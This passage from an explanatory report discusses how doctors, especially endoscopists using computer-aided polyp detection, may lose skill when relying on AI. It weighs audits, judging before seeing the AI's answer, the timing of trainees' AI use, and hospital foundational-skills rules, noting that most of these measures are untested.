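An audit also needs many unaided colonoscopies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would have to compare about 820 from before AI with 820 from after. A doctor who does 500 colonoscopies a year, 50 of them without AI, would take about 16 years to reach 820. Ten such doctors together would take less than two. An audit can therefore warn a clinic that its unaided detection is slipping, but any one doctor's results would mostly reflect chance.

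Auditing reveals a loss of skill but does not in itself prevent it. Feedback from an audit might lead doctors to search more carefully, but nobody has tested whether this protects them from deskilling. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in April proposes regular meetings where doctors would discuss the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. These meetings could expose the AI's errors and doctors' failures to catch them, but would not show how well the doctors perform without AI.

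### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatrist at Temple University, advises doctors in AAMCNews to "do the work first, consult AI second." Nguyen, in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, explains the reasoning with the example of chest pain. In a study of more than 42 million visits to US emergency departments for chest pain, only 5.1% of patients had an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. The doctor's first task is to think of the other possible causes, and a trainee who begins by asking an AI for a list never practises making one. Nguyen wants doctors to commit to a view, use the AI to challenge it, and then make the final decision themselves.

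Kunar's experiments give some support to judging first, but they measured performance with computer prompts, not the skill that remains without them. Du-Crow's participants also searched less of the image at first when they expected prompts. Neither study tested whether this order keeps people better at searching alone months later.

The method suits a written case or a mammogram better than a live colonoscopy, where CADe tends to draw its box before the doctor would have reacted. A manufacturer could delay the box by a few seconds so the doctor has time to notice the polyp herself, but by then the camera may have moved past it. Wachter suggests designing tools that periodically test or coach the user. For example, CADe software could hide its boxes for a short stretch of bowel, then show the doctor what she missed while she can still go back. This would combine practice with feedback, but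 it is also untested.

### When trainees should start using AI

Some medical schools have considered banning AI for students' first years of training, according to Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. AAMCNews describes a professor at George Washington University who sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed, and a University of Missouri committee that has worked on a new curriculum in which students might have to find the errors in an AI's output. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. None of these accounts includes a test of whether the measures protect trainees' skills.

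Endoscopy experts do not agree that trainees should wait before using AI. Mori and colleagues make no recommendation on when to introduce it, citing the limited evidence. Pedersen and colleagues would give it to trainees and early-career doctors first.

*Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training* (Lei, Marlicz and colleagues, 2026) also argues against withholding AI, though it accepts that starting too early risks dependency. It compares CADe to the scope guide, a device that shows the instrument's position inside the body. It says trainees learn to combine the guide's picture with what they see and feel, and can adapt when the guide is absent. The analogy is only partly convincing, because a scope guide helps with steering and does not point out polyps. The paper also appears to cite the small comparison by Orzeszko and colleagues. A proper test would randomise trainees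 to start with CADe immediately or after a few hundred unaided colonoscopies, then compare how well they detect polyps without it.

Sam Amirfar, chief medical and information officer at the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, requires all staff to be able to perform a task themselves before they use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. The rule is a sensible protection against never-skilling, but a single check at the start cannot prevent a later decline. All 19 endoscopists in the Polish study would have passed it. Few doctors seem to know of any AI rules where they work. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, only 21% of doctors and 36% of nurses were aware of a published policy on generative AI.
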